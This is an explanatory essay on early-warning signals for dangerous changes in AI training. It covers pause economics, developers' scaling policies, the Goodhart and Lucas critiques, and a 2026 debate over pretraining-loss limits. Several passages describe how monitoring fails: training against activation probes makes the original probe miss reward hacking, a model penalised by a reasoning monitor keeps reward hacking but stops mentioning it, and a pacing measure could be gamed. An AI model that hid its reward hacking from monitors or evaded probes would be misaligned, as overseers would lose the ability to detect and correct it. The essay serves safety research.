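A coincident signal, which changes together with the behavior, can justify a fuller evaluation just as well as a leading one, because the evaluation is meant to find a change that has already happened. Nghiem and colleagues propose using their misalignment monitor this way.

A coincident signal gives much less reason to pause. The pause comes too late to prevent the change, so it avoids only the $200,000 of further training. Since a pause costs $300,000, it would not be worthwhile even if every alarm were correct. The misalignment monitor went off before the change in four of 24 dangerous runs. With that timing, a pause would avoid an average of $250,000 per correct alarm, which is still less than it costs.

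When a leading signal triggers an alarm before the behavior has changed, an evaluation run right away will probably find nothing wrong. A clean result is therefore expected even if the alarm is correct, and isn't a reason to cancel it. The team could repeat the evaluation until the alarm's deadline has passed, or test how easily a little finetuning brings out the behavior.

Researchers report leads in training steps, so the time a team has to respond depends on how long each step takes. Howe's median lead of 975 steps for induction heads lasts 16 minutes if a step takes one second, and 5.4 hours if it takes 20 seconds. Suppose a team needs three hours to run an evaluation and two more to reach a decision. At 20 seconds per step, it has less than half an hour to spare. If it also takes the internal measurement only every 100 steps, the alarm can come as much as 33 minutes later, and the behavior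 may change before the team reaches a decision.

A program can save a checkpoint as soon as the alarm goes off, or pause the run for a few hours without waiting for a meeting. If pausing costs $100,000 a day, a six-hour pause costs $25,000, and the break-even probability falls from 60% to 5%. This assumes six hours is long enough to decide what to do next.

Early warning is less valuable when a team saves checkpoints, because the team can undo a change it noticed late. If the only harm is wasted training, a team that notices the change 1,000 steps late can return to an earlier checkpoint and lose little more than those 1,000 steps. Early warning matters most for harm that a checkpoint can't reverse, such as an agent sending private data out of the company.

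### The margins that developers use now

Many developers can already get advance notice of dangerous abilities without access to activations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical skills make and use chemical or biological weapons. The frameworks also set out when developers will test for these capabilities and how the results affect decisions about training and release. In one kind of test, novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the developer compares the two groups' success rates.

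Setting an alarm's trigger below the dangerous level gives advance notice. For example, in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic planned to test a model each time the model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. Anthropic aimed to set the trigger so that a model reaching it would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

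In the worst case, a model reaches the trigger just after a test. By the next test, its effective compute has grown fourfold and would have to grow by another factor of 1.5 to reach the dangerous level. With a threefold margin, the model could have become dangerous between the two tests. Later versions of the policy changed these details, but any schedule of tests needs a margin larger than the growth between them.

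An internal signal has to improve on this practice, by giving either more notice at the same false-alarm rate or the same notice with fewer resources. A margin works well when an ability grows gradually but fails when the ability jumps, as copying did in Pythia. Internal signals are most likely to be worth measuring for sudden changes like that one.

### Goodhart and Lucas

Economists found in the 1970s that a reliable statistical relation can fail once a government uses it to set policy. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, described a British case in 1975. Economists had found a stable relation between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates, so the Bank expected to control money growth by changing interest rates. In 1971 it removed limits on bank lending, and banks began to compete harder for deposits and borrowers. The money supply then grew much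 faster than the relation implied. Goodhart remarked, half in jest, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when they are used for control.

Robert Lucas gave a more general reason in 1976. One of his examples was the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Economic models of the time implied that a government could keep unemployment down by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas thought the pattern arose because producers can't tell how much of a rise in the price of their own product is general inflation. They attribute part of it to higher demand and produce more.

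In Lucas's model, producers attribute a share of a price rise to their own market. That share is the variance of prices in their market relative to general prices, divided by the sum of this variance and the variance of general prices. If the relative variance is 4 and the general variance is 1, the share is four fifths. If a new policy raises the general variance to 16, the share falls to one fifth, and production responds only a quarter as strongly to the same price rise. Inflation that everyone expects has no effect on production. A forecaster who estimated the relation between prices and production under the old policy would therefore be wrong about the new one, however much data they used.

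Other economists replied that many relations hold when policy changes. Christopher Sims argued in 1982 that most policy decisions are ordinary variations on a familiar pattern, so they give people little reason to change their behavior. David Hendry and others proposed finding periods when policy changed and testing whether the relation stayed the same. In 1995 Neil Ericsson and John Irons reviewed the empirical papers that cited Lucas and found little evidence for his critique in practice.

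Hendry's check suits training runs because researchers can change the policy themselves. Howe's alarm for induction heads passed the check when model width and training language changed, but its fixed lead of 975 steps would not have held at a lower learning rate.

Some responses to an alarm, such as grading more answers or saving a copy of the model, leave the weights unchanged and so don't select for models whose problems the monitor misses. Adjusting the training recipe until the alarm stops going off can do so. If a dataset is harmful and the monitor misses 10% of harmful runs, a team that makes small, irrelevant changes and retrains after each alarm has a 41% chance of getting a run without an alarm within five attempts (1 − 0.9⁵), assuming the misses are independent. That run would look safe even though the data had not improved. The team can guard against this by recording every attempt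 and giving the final model a full evaluation that wasn't used to choose it.

### Training against a probe

Training can put much more direct pressure on a signal than a team's choices do. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained models with penalties computed from the models' activations. One aim was to reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task as intended. The researchers then examined whether the probe used for the penalty could still monitor the trained model.

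The result depended on how the training program used the probe's score. The program can treat the score as a fixed number, so that training only makes answers with low scores more likely, or it can let the gradient pass through the probe, so that training directly changes the activations the probe reads. When the gradient passed through the probe, reward hacking became rarer, but the original probe also became substantially worse at detecting it. A newly fitted linear probe could still detect it. Someone who watched only the original probe would have had no obvious sign that it had become much less reliable.

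When no gradient passed through the score, the original probe remained largely reliable. Fel and colleagues caution that it may not always remain so, because the activations keep changing and earlier work found that training with or without such a gradient can produce a model that escapes its monitor. They call this effect "circumvention" to avoid suggesting that a gradient intends to hide anything.

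Their experiments on images show why a probe that raises no alarm needs several checks. An image model learned to tell land birds from water birds, using pictures in which the background always matched the type of bird. After ordinary training, its accuracy was only 51.6% on the worst combination of bird and background. Penalizing the model for relying on the background raised this to between 93% and 97.7%. Some penalties left the background as readable as before, while others removed information about it from the layer where the researchers applied them.

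A third outcome was harder to recognize. At a middle layer, the researchers used an older method that removes the information a linear probe can read. These were the AUROCs for detecting the background there:

| Monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original linear probe | 0.44 |
| Newly fitted linear probe | 0.59 |
| Newly fitted nonlinear probe | Above 0.98 |

Both linear probes worked again within two layers, so the information had stayed in the model throughout. Fel and colleagues recommend checking the original probe first, then a refitted linear probe, a nonlinear probe and a different layer. The last resort is a separate model that evaluates the inputs or outputs, although it can't show what the trained model represents.

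The safest way to use a signal as an early warning is to keep it out of the training objective. A team that wants to penalize a trait through a probe could reserve another measurement for the alarm, though both may rely on the same information and fail together. The team should also retest the alarm after training. In an experiment on harmful answers, Fel and colleagues took the reward from a frozen copy of the starting model. At the same level of usefulness, this produced less harmful behavior than using probes that they kept updating, and it damaged monitoring less.

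Written reasoning can lose its value as a warning in a similar way. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model whenever a monitor found signs of reward hacking in its written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the model continued to reward hack but stopped mentioning it there. They therefore recommended against applying strong training pressure to a model's written reasoning.

### Pacing development by pretraining loss

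In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic debated an alarm that would trigger a much larger response, a shared limit on how far companies may develop their models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the limit on November 22. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 50%, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2.

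Pachocki also published OpenAI's own record of the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" once the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models to get better at recognizing tests, and current methods of checking their alignment to become less reliable. He proposes a limit that companies would not cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

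This forecast has a serious weakness as an early warning because it doesn't specify a particular ability. Almost any impressive result could count as a success, and nobody could tell when an alarm was false. The warning time is also shrinking. A model's loss would have taken about 11 months to fall from 0.70 to 0.68 at the earlier pace, but would take about seven weeks at the 2026 pace, which may be less time than companies need to agree on a response.

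A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and that crossing each threshold should require evidence of adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin reports that they support perplexity as the shared measure, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ", and want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They don't say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

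Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called the loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't include what the model learns afterward from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives some of Kaplan's figures. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3 in the same way. Higher capability scores are better:

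| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Starting point for comparison | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection, which is close to Goodhart's problem, is that companies could game the measure. According to 凤凰网科技, he argues that changes to training can make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. OpenAI recorded its 13 losses when a low loss was simply a sign of good work, so those results can't show how well loss would track ability once a company had a reason to keep its loss high.

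Kaplan's third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and says flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

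Loss per token is hard to compare between companies because their models split text differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120, but one divides it into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their average losses are 1.00 and 0.75. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would correct for this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set.

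Larsen and colleagues agree that companies could game a perplexity limit. They would want auditors to inspect the training data and algorithms and to look for deliberately hidden abilities. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, then advance very quickly if the limit ended. They still favor the proposal because it would slow development now and companies could improve the standard later. They argue that it would be harder to game than a requirement to write a convincing safety case.

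A probe score would be an even riskier basis for such a limit, because training against a probe can make it unreliable. A team that uses a probe only for its own warnings has good reason to keep it accurate. But if the score determined whether a company could continue training, the company would benefit from a low score whether or not the model was safe, and outsiders would need access to the model's activations to check whether the score was reliable.
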